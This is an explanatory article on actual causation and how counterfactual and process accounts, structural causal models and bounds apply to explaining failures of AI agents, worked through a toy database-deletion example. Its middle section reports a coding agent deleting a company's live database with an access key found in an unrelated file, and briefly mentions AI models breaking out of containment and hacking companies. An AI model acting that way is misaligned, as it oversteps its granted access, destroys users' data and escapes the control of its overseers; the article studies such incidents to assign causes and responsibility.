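# Actual causation in sequences of decisions under chance, and how it is used to explain what AI agents do

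## What it means to ask what caused an outcome

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome, such as a spark and the fire it started, or a dose and the death it caused. People usually ask about it when they know the outcome but disagree about how it came about. Philosophers have proposed many tests for settling such disagreements, and lawyers and computer scientists have adapted them. The tests are hardest to apply when the outcome follows several decisions and chance affects what happens after each one. AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly choose an action and observe the result, produce histories of this kind.

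The database example illustrates the difficulty. An agent must free space on a full disk in a system that also holds a company's live table of customer records. At step 1 the agent either backs up the table or skips the backup, and it can't make one later. At step 2 it must run either a broad delete command, which deletes the live table with probability 0.5, or a narrow one, which deletes it with probability 0.1. If the table is deleted and there is no backup, the records are lost. If there is a backup, the system tries to restore the table, and the restore fails with probability 0.1.

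The agent chooses partly at random. It skips the backup with probability 0.6, and it picks the broad command with probability 0.7, whatever happened at step 1. Four pairs of actions are possible:

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Probability of losing the records |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Broad | 0.5 |
| Skip | Narrow | 0.1 |
| Backup | Broad | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| Backup | Narrow | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

Weighting each row by how often the agent picks that pair gives a loss probability of about 0.24 before the agent has done anything.

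In the recorded run, the agent skips the backup, runs the broad command and hits the table, and the records are lost. People might disagree about which event caused the loss. One engineer might name the skipped backup, because a backup would probably have saved the data. Another might name the broad command, because the narrow one is one-fifth as likely to hit the table. A third person might blame bad luck, because half of all runs with these two actions end without damage. All three have the numbers right, but they have no agreed standard for when an event counts as a cause.

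### Particular causes and general ones

The word "cause" covers two kinds of claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) contrasts "the drought caused the famine", which is about one drought and one famine, with "drowsy driving causes crashes", which is about drowsy driving in general. Philosophers call the first kind "token", "singular" or "actual" causation, and the second kind "type" or "general" causation.

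"Skipping backups causes data loss" is a general claim, and it is true in the database example because the agent goes on to lose the records with probability 0.38 after skipping a backup and 0.038 after taking one. But we can't infer from this claim what caused the outcome of a particular run. If the agent skips the backup, runs the broad command and misses the table, the claim is still true, but there is no loss for the skip to have caused. If the agent takes a backup, hits the table and the restore fails, the company loses its records, but skipping the backup can't be the cause because the agent didn't skip it.

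Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, points out that claims of actual causation depend on how events actually played out. He adds that people typically make these claims after the fact, and that they matter a good deal for judgments of moral responsibility and legal liability. Fatemi and Gowda (2024), in *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why*, separate "what" questions, which start from a cause and look for its effects (what does this medication do?), from "why" questions, which start from an effect and look for its causes (why did the Chernobyl reactor explode?). Asking what caused the loss of the records is a "why" question.

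The question can also have several correct answers. The philosopher Hall observes in *Two Concepts of Causation* that when lightning starts a forest fire, the oxygen in the air is also a cause, in an inclusive sense. People leave the oxygen out because it is not salient, and Hall warns against mistaking that habit for a fact about what the causes were. In the same inclusive sense, the full disk is a candidate cause of the lost records, since without it the agent would have had nothing to delete. The three engineers could therefore all be right. Whether each of their events is *a* cause is a separate question from which one an incident report should emphasize.

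### Two families of accounts

Counterfactual accounts, whose best-known modern form comes from the philosopher David Lewis, compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the simplest version, an event caused the outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test, as in "the window would not have broken but for Suzy's throw." In the recorded run, the hit passes the test, because a command that misses the table destroys nothing. The skip probably passes too, because if the agent had taken a backup, the records would have survived unless the restore had failed. More elaborate versions still require a cause to make a difference to the outcome, but they hold selected other events fixed when making the comparison.

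Process accounts, which philosophers associate mainly with Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe, trace what actually happened. On these accounts, an event caused the outcome if a connected chain of intermediate events led from it to the outcome. The broad command is an obvious candidate because the agent issued it, the system carried it out, the deletion reached the customer table, and the records disappeared. Some recent versions track the probability of the outcome instead of a physical chain, and identify causes as the events along the way that raised it. Fatemi and Gowda take this approach, partly because nobody can observe what would have happened in a run that did not take place.

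Hall calls the two relations dependence and production, and argues that they are separate kinds of causation. Skipping a backup, for example, is an omission. The loss may well depend on it, but it is hard to see how a backup that never existed could pass anything along a chain to the customer table. On Hall's view, outcomes can depend on omissions, but omissions cannot produce them. So the engineer who names the skip and the engineer who names the command may both be right, because they may be using different concepts of causation.

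Not everyone finds omissions so awkward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the philosopher David Armstrong, who held that only positive factors drive what happens, with the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who treated a negative statement as another way of describing the world. If Anna takes a stroll when she should be watering her plant, "Anna's failure to water it" can describe the stroll. Likewise, "the agent skipped the backup" could describe a real event, the agent going straight to the delete command. It is doubtful that this shows the skip produced the loss, because going straight to the delete command leads to the loss only through the command itself.

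The two families also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose Suzy's stone breaks a window that Billy would have broken a moment later if she had not thrown. The breaking does not depend on Suzy's throw, so a simple but-for test does not count the throw as a cause. A process account does, because her stone is the one that went through the glass.

No account is generally accepted. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics of Causation*, reviews the main candidates and finds that none gives a complete analysis, although some complement one another. Hitchcock finds that none of the mathematical definitions available in 2021 matched people's judgments in every case. *Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) combines dependence and production in a single definition that gives the expected answer on the standard test cases over which earlier definitions disagreed. Even with this definition,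 the answer in a case like Suzy's depends on whether the model includes the intermediate events, such as her stone hitting the glass, that show how the outcome came about.

### The example as a model

To apply any of these accounts precisely, we need a description of the agent and its surroundings. For decisions under chance, this is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has *states*, which contain everything about the present that matters for predicting the future, and *actions*, which are the options open to the agent. The current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state.

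In the database example, the first state is a full disk with no backup. The state after step 1 includes whether a backup exists, since this affects later outcomes. The state after step 2 also includes whether the command hit the table, and the final state is either "records intact" or "records lost". The probabilities of moving between these states are 0.5 and 0.1 for the two commands, and 0.1 for a failed restore. The agent's *policy* is separate from these probabilities. It is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses its actions, here with probability 0.6 for skipping the backup and 0.7 for the broad command. The recorded sequence of states, actions and chance results is a *run*, which many papers call a trajectory.

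An MDP gives the probability of what follows any action, including actions the agent did not take. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that this is not enough for a counterfactual account. The model gives the probability that a narrow command hits the table, but not whether a narrow command would have hit it in this particular run, in which the broad command did.

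To ask that question, researchers turn to a *structural causal model*: a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved noise. Four variables cover the database example. Let B be 1 if the agent takes a backup, C be 1 if it picks the broad command, H be 1 if the command hits the table and L be 1 if the records are lost. The equations then have this form:

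- B = a function of noise alone
- C = a function of noise alone, because the policy ignores what happened at step 1
- H = a function of C and noise
- L = 1 if H = 1 and either B = 0 or the restore would fail; otherwise L = 0

Whether a restore would fail is a noise term. Once every noise term has a value, the equations yield exactly one run. In the recorded run, B = 0 and the other three variables equal 1.

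An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. To work out what would have happened with a backup, we replace the equation for B with B = 1 and solve the rest with the same noise. B does not appear in the equations for C or H, so the agent still runs the broad command and still hits the table. The records are then lost only if the restore would have failed. We can't tell from the log whether it would have, because no restore ran, but in the model the probability of failure is 0.1.

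Setting H to 0 guarantees that L = 0. It leaves the skip and the broad command unchanged, because intervening on a variable can affect only what comes after it. Setting C to 0, so that the agent runs the narrow command, requires recalculating H, and the result depends on how the equation for H combines the command with the noise. Different equations can produce the same probabilities, 0.5 and 0.1, but give different values of H when C is set to 0 in this run.

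### What depends on the answer

People who build or rely on AI agents tend to choose what to repair based on what they think caused a failure. In the database example, a company that blames the skipped backup and makes backups compulsory cuts the probability of loss from about 0.24 to 0.038. If it blames the command and permits only narrow deletes, the probability falls to 0.064. If it blames bad luck and changes nothing, the probability stays at 0.24. Because this toy case supplies the probabilities, the company could compare the repairs directly without deciding what caused the one recorded loss. Real companies seldom have these probabilities, and a diagnosis of a single failed run may be the best guide they have.

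A real incident from April 2026 followed much the same pattern. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using the coding agent Cursor, powered by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a piece of cloud storage, using an access key it had found in an unrelated file. The storage belonged to the live database. A single call to the cloud provider, Railway, deleted the data and appeared to delete the backups too, though Railway later restored everything.

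Several events and conditions could be called causes of that deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab describes an agent that had no instruction to delete a database and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else. He also acknowledges that the access key opened the whole account, far more than the work required, and that Railway's programming interface carried out deletions at once with no way to undo them, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo them. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. Railway's repairs addressed causes within its control and did not change how the agent chooses its actions. Deletions through the programming interface now wait 48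 hours, and the company said it would reconsider how it presents the different levels of access.

When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking. Live Science cautions that such explanations are poor evidence of what led to the deletion, because they are generated text shaped by training data and the conversation.

The answer also affects who must account for the damage. Crane said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. In August 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of containment and hacked other companies, Stan (2026) found no clear legal answer to the question in her title, *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* Triantafyllou and colleagues first use actual causation to identify the actions that were critical to the outcome, then use responsibility attribution to measure how far each decision-maker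 is responsible for it. An error at the first stage carries over into the second. If only the unlucky hit is found to have caused the loss in the database example, no decision-maker can be held responsible for it.

People can disagree about what caused an outcome even when they agree that it happened. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of a Swedish competition show. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it. The programme director blamed a failed backup system. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and attributed the loss to "the human factor", not to AI. The first two explanations are compatible, because a deletion and a missing backup can both be causes of the same loss. TV4's finding is harder to reconcile with the first explanation, and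 that disagreement may be as much about the facts as about what counts as a cause.

### What sequence and chance add

Textbook cases of actual causation leave out most of what makes an agent's run hard to judge. In Hitchcock's examples, Billy and Suzy never miss, any stone that reaches the window is enough to break it, and there are only one or two throws.

In a longer sequence, later choices can depend on earlier ones. The agent in the database example picks its command without regard to the backup, but a more careful agent might run the broad command only when it has a backup and the narrow one only when it has none. For that agent, the probability of a loss is 0.1 if it skips the backup and 0.05 if it takes one, so skipping the backup doubles the risk instead of multiplying it by ten. The counterfactual question changes too, because if this agent had taken the backup, it would then have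 run the broad command instead of the narrow one. Triantafyllou and colleagues argue that well-known definitions of actual causation do not fully account for this dependence between actions.

The risk of the outcome changes during a run. In the recorded run it starts at about 0.24, rises to 0.38 when the agent skips the backup and to 0.5 when it chooses the broad command, and reaches 1 when the command hits the table. The risk can also fall. In a run with a backup, a broad command and a hit, it is 0.1 just after the hit, twice what it was just before, and a successful restore reduces it to zero. An event can therefore make an outcome much more likely in a run where the outcome never occurs. These figures also depend on what the agent will do next. The 0.38 after a skip is an average over the agent's policy, and would be 0.5 if the agent were certain to choose the broad command and 0.1 if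 it were certain to choose the narrow one.

When chance is involved, a cause need not guarantee its effect, and the effect may be possible without the cause. Fatemi and Gowda adopt this as one of their axioms. Skipping the backup fits this description, because 62 percent of runs that begin with a skip end with the records intact, while some runs with a backup lose them.

Finally, a rerun may end differently by chance. Suppose an engineer suspects that skipping the backup caused the loss of the records, so they restart the agent with a compulsory backup, let it run the broad command again and find the records intact. This does not confirm the suspicion, because the records survive 50 percent of the time even without the backup, compared with 95 percent with it. Many reruns would show the difference between these rates, but not whether a backup would have saved the records in the run that failed.

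## Turning a recorded run into a causal model

To judge whether a backup would have saved the records in the failed run, an investigator needs a model in which an action can change while the luck of that run stays the same. Building one takes five steps: naming the outcome and its time, listing the candidate events, stating the alternative to each, choosing the state variables, and writing the equations. A careless choice in any of the first four steps can change which events count as causes.

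### From the log to the equations

The definition of an outcome should include a time, because many bad outcomes would have happened eventually anyway. If the disk in the database example was due to fail a week later and destroy the table, losing the records on Monday may depend on what the agent did that day, but losing them by the end of the month may not. In the recorded run, the outcome is that the records are gone once the command and any restore have finished.

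The candidate causes are the skipped backup, the broad command and the hit. The analysis can't identify an event as a cause if it isn't on the list, so an investigator who lists only the agent's actions will never find that a cloud provider's settings contributed to a loss.

Each candidate then needs an alternative, because "the event did not happen" is ambiguous when several other things could have happened instead. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) calls the chosen alternative the "counterfactual foil". In the paper's example, Ann takes two aspirins for a headache. If she had not taken two, she might have taken none, or three, or some paracetamol, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Her headache might have ended differently in each case.

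In the database example, the only alternative to skipping the backup is taking it, and the only alternative to the broad command is the narrow one. Suppose the agent also had a medium command, which hits the table with probability 0.4, and that the medium and narrow commands hit only in cases where the broad one would too. Given that the broad command did hit, the medium one would also have hit with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, and the narrow one with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The probability that the table would still have been hit if the agent had not run the broad command therefore depends on which command replaces it. An investigator can name one alternative, ask whether any of them would have avoided the loss, or average over them. An equal-weight average gives 0.5, which is not the probability for either command.

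The state variables include whatever later events depend on. They also determine how finely the model divides the run, and some verdicts about preemption depend on that choice.

Each variable also needs a time index. A full disk leads the agent to delete files, and deleting files makes the disk less full. With one variable for disk space and one for deletion, each would appear in the other's equation, and there would be no order in which to solve the equations. Indexing by time removes the cycle because space at step 1 affects the command at step 1, which affects space at step 2, and no variable affects an earlier one. The index also distinguishes an intervention that makes the command narrow at one step from one that makes it narrow at every step.

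Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, write the equations for an MDP in this form:

- next state = g(current state, action, noise)
- action = h(current state, separate noise)

The function g is deterministic, so all the randomness in the environment comes from the noise, which is drawn independently at each step. For any MDP, some choice of g and noise distribution reproduces the transition probabilities. The approach comes from *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing and colleagues, 2019), which used structural causal models to work out how logged episodes would have gone under other actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues extend the conversion to several agents, adding equations for what each agent observes and knows when it acts.

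### What transition probabilities leave out

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort questions about causes into three layers, which they associate with seeing, doing and imagining. "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" belongs to the second layer. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" belongs to the third, because it concerns a case whose result is already known. An MDP can be used to answer questions only in the first two layers. Its 0.1 chance of a narrow hit is an average over all cases, but whatever made the broad command hit in the recorded run may also have made a narrow command more or less dangerous than usual.

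With a structural causal model, the calculation has three steps. First, the investigator infers what the noise must have been like, given what happened. They then intervene to set the alternative action, and predict the new outcome using the inferred noise instead of a fresh draw.

To try this on the database example, let the noise behind the hit be a number U, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and let the broad command hit whenever U is below 0.5. Since the broad command did hit, U must have been below 0.5, and every value in that range is equally likely. The next step is to set the command to narrow, and here the investigator has to decide which values of U make a narrow command hit. Any set of values with a total length of 0.1 will reproduce the transition probability. Three such sets are:

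| How the unlucky cases relate | Narrow command hits when | Overall chance of a narrow hit | Chance of a narrow hit, given that the broad command hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | U is from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Independent | U is below 0.05, or from 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 |
| Nested | U is below 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 |

There was no backup, so the records would have survived a narrow command if and only if it missed them. The probability that using a narrow command instead of the broad one would have prevented the loss is therefore 1, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the model. All three models have the same MDP but give different probabilities for the recorded run, so the conversion is not unique.

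A company could not tell the three models apart by recording more runs like these. In all three, the narrow command would hit the table in about 10 percent of a million runs. The models differ only in what the two commands would have done under the same random draw, and each run uses only one command.

### Gumbel-max models

The most common response is to pick one model on the grounds that its counterfactuals seem reasonable. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed the one that much later work adopted. For each possible next state s, the model draws a separate noise value G(s) from the Gumbel distribution, a standard bell-like curve with a long right tail. The next state is the one with the highest total:

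next state = the s that maximises log P(s | current state, action) + G(s)

This rule selects each state with exactly the probability the MDP assigns to it. In a counterfactual, the G values stay the same and only the probabilities change.

With two possible results, the rule reduces to a threshold. The command hits when G(hit) − G(miss) is greater than log(P(miss)/P(hit)), which is 0 for the broad command and log 9, or about 2.2, for the narrow one. Any difference above 2.2 is also above 0, so the narrow command hits only when the broad one would have hit too. The Gumbel-max answer for the recorded run is 0.2.

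Oberst and Sontag defend the choice because it has a property called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i occurred. Under stability, a different action could have led to another outcome j only if it would have multiplied the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. In symbols, with P for probabilities under the actual action and P′ for those under the alternative, j is ruled out if P′(i)/P(i) ≥ P′(j)/P(j).

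Suppose the broad command missed in a recorded run. Switching to the narrow command multiplies the probability of a miss by 1.8 and that of a hit by 0.2, so stability implies that the narrow command would have missed too. The narrow command therefore hits only in cases where the broad one does, and the probability that it would have hit, given that the broad one hit, is again 0.2. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that, for a two-valued action and a two-valued outcome, stability implies monotonicity, meaning that switching to the action with the lower risk never turns a good result into a bad one. With more than two outcomes, stability may not determine the answer, which can then also depend on the Gumbel-max rule.

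Whether 0.2 is right for a real system depends on how the commands work. If the broad command deletes everything the narrow one would and more, nesting is the natural assumption. If the narrow command selects files by age and the broad one by folder, the narrow one might hit a table that the broad one would miss. Oberst and Sontag accept that data cannot test the assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues, who use Gumbel-max models in their experiments, warn that the choice of model can significantly affect claims about causes.

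Oberst and Sontag tried the method on a simulated hospital ward for sepsis patients, with four vital signs and three treatments. They generated 1,000 patient histories from a good treatment policy, hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, learned an MDP from the remaining data, and derived a new policy from it. The new policy scored higher than the original on standard evaluation methods and on the average over counterfactual histories, but it did much worse in fresh simulations. The individual histories were more useful. In about 10 percent of them, the patient had died but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have led to discharge. In one of these, a doctor reading the chart could have seen that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A better noise model would not have fixed the problem, because it was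 caused by the missing state variables.

### Finding the smallest change that would have helped

With a causal model, an investigator can ask which changes to the agent's actions would have given a better result. Tsirtsis and colleagues search for the best alternative sequence that differs from the recorded one in at most k actions. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the run. For every state, number of remaining steps and number of remaining changes, it compares keeping the recorded action with using one change to switch to the best alternative, and stores the better option. This avoids trying every combination of actions, and the running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The researchers tested the algorithm on synthetic data and on real data from cognitive behavioural therapy.

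Suppose k is 1 in the recorded database run. Changing only the backup would have saved the records with probability 0.9, and changing only the command would have saved them with probability 0.8 in the Gumbel-max model, so the backup is the best single change. If k is 2, the agent could have made both changes, and the probability of saving the records would have been 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98.

However, the advice for k = 1 depends on how the unlucky cases are related. If they are independent, the narrow command would also have saved the records with probability 0.9, and the two changes tie. If they are disjoint, the command would certainly have saved the records, so it is the best single change. Two engineers with the same logs, transition probabilities and algorithm could therefore give the company different explanations because of an assumption that neither can check.

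### Bounds instead of a single number

The alternative is to report the whole range of answers that fit the data. Dawid and colleagues show how to do this for a yes-or-no cause and outcome. In their made-up drug trial, 30 percent of headache patients recover with aspirin and 12 percent recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Assuming she resembles the people in the trial, the probability that she would not have recovered without aspirin is between 0.6 and 1, and the trial data can't narrow that range.

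The same reasoning works for the two delete commands. Let x be the share of cases in which both would hit. Then only the broad command hits in 0.5 − x of cases, only the narrow one in 0.1 − x, and neither in 0.4 + x. None of these shares can be negative, so x is between 0 and 0.1. Given that the broad command hit, the probability that the narrow one would also have hit is x/0.5, which is between 0 and 0.2. The probability that the loss depended on the broad command is therefore between 0.8 and 1.

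This range is wide but still useful. Dawid and colleagues note that whenever an exposure more than doubles the risk, the probability of causation exceeds one half, which may satisfy a court that decides on the balance of probabilities. The broad command multiplies the risk by five, so its probability of causation exceeds one half under every compatible model. An exposure that less than doubles the risk may also have a probability of causation above one half.

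Skipping the backup made the difference with probability 0.9. According to *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019), the probabilities determine the answer only in degenerate cases, where at least one of them is 0 or 1. Here, one of them is 1, because a hit without a backup is certain to destroy the records. The recorded loss therefore carries no information about whether a restore would have failed, and the probability of a failed restore stays at exactly 0.1. The probabilities for the skipped backup (0.9) and the broad command (at least 0.8) can add up to more than 1 because one loss can depend on both.

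*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends such bounds to whole MDPs. It builds on an existing method in which each value of the noise stands for one complete rule, giving a next state for every combination of state and action. A computer then searches for the probabilities over these rules that make a given counterfactual as likely or as unlikely as possible. This search is difficult because there are so many rules, with 10 to the power of 40 for just ten states and four actions. Lally and colleagues prove that, for MDPs, short formulas always give the same bounds as the search, using only the transition probabilities of the recorded action and the alternative.

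Without further assumptions, their formulas give the same range for the narrow command, 0 to 0.2. Over a long run such ranges can compound until they are almost uninformative, so Lally and colleagues add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability, which they apply only to the recorded transition. The second is counterfactual monotonicity, which means that in the counterfactual case, the observed outcome can't be less likely than it ordinarily would be, and a possible outcome that didn't occur can't be more likely. Since the broad command hit, the narrow command's chance of hitting can't be below its usual 0.1, so the range narrows to 0.1 to 0.2, which excludes the disjoint model. Oberst and Sontag's version of stability leaves only 0.2, because it also constrains what would have happened after a miss.

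A Gumbel-max model can violate the second assumption. In a three-state example, Lally and colleagues found that the model raised the counterfactual probability of one state from 0.6 to 0.65, even though that state could have occurred in the recorded transition and did not.

They then compared two sets of policies for improving on recorded runs in simulated environments. They chose one set to maximise the worst-case value over all models within the bounds, and the other by assuming that the Gumbel-max model was correct. The table shows each set's average value in the worst compatible model over 100 recorded runs, and the average width of the bounds.

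| Environment | Policy from bounds | Gumbel-max policy | Average width of bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable | 346 | 304 | 0.08 |
| GridWorld, less predictable | −81 | −230 | 0.55 |
| Sepsis | 1,660 | −85 | 0.14 |
| Frozen Lake | 37 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Aircraft | −99 | −221 | 0.18 |

A policy built for the worst case should do best in a worst-case comparison, but the size of the gaps shows how much an investigator can lose by trusting a single model that is wrong. Average results were more mixed, with the Gumbel-max policy doing better for a sepsis run that had ended in catastrophe. Computing the bounds was also 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

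An investigator who uses the formulas still needs judgment about the state variables. Suppose the investigator treats "backup and hit" and "no backup and hit" as two unrelated states of the MDP. The formulas then allow any probability from 0 to 1 that the same broad command would have hit the table if the agent had first taken a backup. The equation for H in the database example rules this out, because H depends on the command and the noise but not on the backup. The investigator has to know this about the system and build it into the equations.

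Real transition probabilities are also estimates. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each one to lie in an interval. If a company knew only that the broad command hits with probability 0.4 to 0.6 and the narrow one with probability 0.05 to 0.15, the range of 0.1 to 0.2 would widen to between 0.05 and 0.375. The method then searches for the fewest action changes that would have met a target in every model consistent with the data. For the database run with its exact probabilities, taking the backup alone guarantees at least an 85 percent chance of survival, while a 95 percent target requires both changes.

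In one GridWorld run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have let the agent avoid the fire in most cases, but it would never have reached the goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in more than 60 percent of cases. So the number of actions to blame depends on which better outcome the investigator has in mind. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were needed. Lally and colleagues describe their minimal changes as a robust analogue of actual causes, because identifying an actual cause requires knowing the equations and the noise, while their method requires an improvement in expectation across all the candidates.

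### Dawid's objection

Bounds are a reasonable response to missing information, but the statistician Philip Dawid raised a more basic objection in a 2000 paper. He argued that nobody can observe counterfactual quantities or check the modelling assumptions about them, even though the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. The three models of the delete commands are an example, because they make identical predictions about everything that can be observed but give different answers about the run that failed.

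Dawid objects mainly to using counterfactuals to make decisions. Ann needs only the recovery rates of 30 and 12 percent to decide whether to take an aspirin. Likewise, a company choosing between compulsory backups and narrow deletes needs only their loss rates, which are the same in all three models. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) made the same point against newer proposals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others for choosing medical treatments, calling the proposals "dangerously misguided". For questions about what caused a known outcome, Dawid and colleagues accept that there is currently no alternative to modelling what would have happened otherwise. They ask only that people take seriously how little the data can establish.

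Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, replies to the original paper that ordinary scientific laws already have counterfactual content. Ohm's law gives the voltage that a resistor would have had at a different current, and nobody rejects the law on the grounds that the two currents can't flow at once. Pearl also points out that some of the assumptions are testable. For instance, comparing experimental with non-experimental data can refute monotonicity. This comparison helps when people's choices carry information about their luck, but not in the database example, where the agent chooses at random and its logs would show the same rates as a controlled experiment.

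Pearl's boldest argument is that a counterfactual conclusion either has no practical consequences, so a mistake in it does no harm, or has consequences that can be used to test it. The database example suggests a gap in this argument. A finding that the broad command caused the loss might decide who pays for it, but if the finding is wrong, later observations might never reveal the mistake.

Pearl's proposal to test such claims by repetition is more useful. He reads the claim that aspirin cured Ann's headache as a prediction that aspirin will help with her next one, which she can check as long as she has not changed in the meantime. Similarly, an investigator can restore a software agent's system to the moment before the command and run the narrow command instead. This works if the bad luck came from a lasting feature of the system, such as the folder where the table was stored, because the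 restored copy will have the same feature. If the hit depended on the exact timing of two processes, that timing can differ in each restored copy, and many repetitions will only reproduce the already known probability of 0.1. Pearl holds that such everyday randomness reflects ignorance of the underlying conditions, but even if he is right, an investigator can reproduce only the conditions they know about.

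The objection is still a serious one, and *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes it as a central criticism of decision methods that depend on counterfactuals. The paper discusses two remedies. The first is to use bounds and judge each option by its worst case, but this can be too cautious to produce any recommendation. The second is to use only additive measures of value, which can be calculated from the observable probabilities alone. The second remedy is of little use for actual causation, because "the broad command hit and the narrow one would have missed" is a claim about both results together, which a sum of separate terms for each result cannot express.

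Evidence about the mechanism helps most. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) notes that observing a further characteristic of the case, or an intermediate step between cause and outcome, can tighten the bounds. If the log showed that the customer table was in a folder that only the broad command could reach, the probability that a narrow command would have hit it would be exactly 0, instead of somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Without such evidence, an investigator can keep the range, or drop the hidden noise and let an equation have several possible outputs.

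## Testing whether the outcome depended on an event

The best-known tests for a cause check whether the outcome depended on it, and most of them go back to David Lewis's *Causation* (1973). Lewis starts from David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect "never had existed", and uses it to define dependence between two events that both occurred, in the same terms as the but-for test.

Lewis decides what would have happened by comparing possible worlds, or complete ways things could have gone. "If the command had missed the table, the records would have survived" is true if some world where the command missed and the records survived is closer to ours than any world where it missed and the records were lost. A world can be close to ours even if it contains a small miracle, such as a deletion that stops for no reason, as long as it matches ours over a long stretch of history. Hitchcock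 compares this small miracle to an intervention in a structural causal model.

An outcome doesn't always depend on its causes, so Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if a chain of dependences connects them. Suppose Suzy throws a stone and breaks a window, while Billy stands beside her, ready to throw his own stone only if she doesn't. The breaking doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But the flight of her stone depends on her throw, and the breaking depends on the flight. If her stone had vanished in mid-air, the window would not have broken, because Billy would still have seen her throw and kept hold of his stone. Suzy's throw was therefore a cause of the breaking.

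As Hitchcock points out, this chain exists only in a model that has a variable for the stone's flight. Defining causation by chains can also count too many events as causes. Suppose the agent in the database example takes a backup, the command hits the table, and the system restores the table. The restore depends on the hit, because without the hit there would have been nothing to restore, and the records' survival depends on the restore. By Lewis's definition, the hit therefore caused the records to survive. Hitchcock makes the same objection with an example in which Billy blocks Suzy's stone. Her throw causes the block, and the block keeps the window intact, but few people would say that her throw kept the window intact.

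Lewis limited his 1973 analysis to deterministic worlds, where the laws and the past allow only one future. The database example shows why. If the agent had taken a backup, the restore might have worked or failed, and neither result seems closer to what actually happened. So it isn't true that the records *would* have survived, and by this test skipping the backup didn't cause their loss. Nor did choosing the broad command, because a narrow one might have hit the table too. By this test, the only cause is the command hitting the table, which wasn't one of the agent's decisions.

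### Comparing chances

In 1986 Lewis published a version of this test for chancy worlds, which compares probabilities instead of outcomes. *Overlappings* (Schaffer, 2000) summarises it as saying that an event caused an outcome if both occurred and the outcome's chance would have been smaller by a large factor without the event. Hitchcock explains in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?* that these are the chances at the time of the event, not later. Lewis meant this as a sufficient condition for causation. He again extended it with chains, so an event also counts as a cause if a series of such dependences links it to the outcome.

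If the agent continues to follow its policy, the chance of a loss is 0.38 after it skips the backup and would have been 0.038 if it had made one, a tenfold difference. Once the agent has skipped the backup, the chance is 0.5 with the broad command and would have been 0.1 with the narrow one, a fivefold difference. The chance is 1 after the hit and would have been 0 after a miss. All three events now qualify as causes.

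Because Lewis compares chances by their ratio, a small difference between chances can count as much as a large one. After a backup, the broad command gives a 0.05 chance of loss and the narrow one 0.01, which is a fivefold difference but only four percentage points. The ratio also differs depending on whether the outcome is losing the records or keeping them. Skipping a backup raises the chance of loss from 0.038 to 0.38, a factor of ten, while taking one raises the chance that the records survive from 0.62 to 0.962, a factor of about 1.55. Someone who requires a large factor may therefore accept that skipping a backup caused a loss but deny that taking one caused the records to survive.

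These chances have to come from a causal model, not raw frequencies. Hitchcock gives the example of Barney, who smokes, coughs and develops lung cancer. People who cough get lung cancer more often than people who don't, because many of them smoke. But Barney's cough did not cause his cancer, since without the cough he would still have been a smoker. Likewise, if agents skip backups mainly on badly configured systems, losses may be more common in their logs after a skipped backup even if the backups are useless.

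### The chances at the time and the verdict in hindsight

The tenfold difference describes the situation at step 1. After the loss, an investigator can instead keep the hit fixed and ask whether a backup would have saved the records. The probability that it would have is 0.9.

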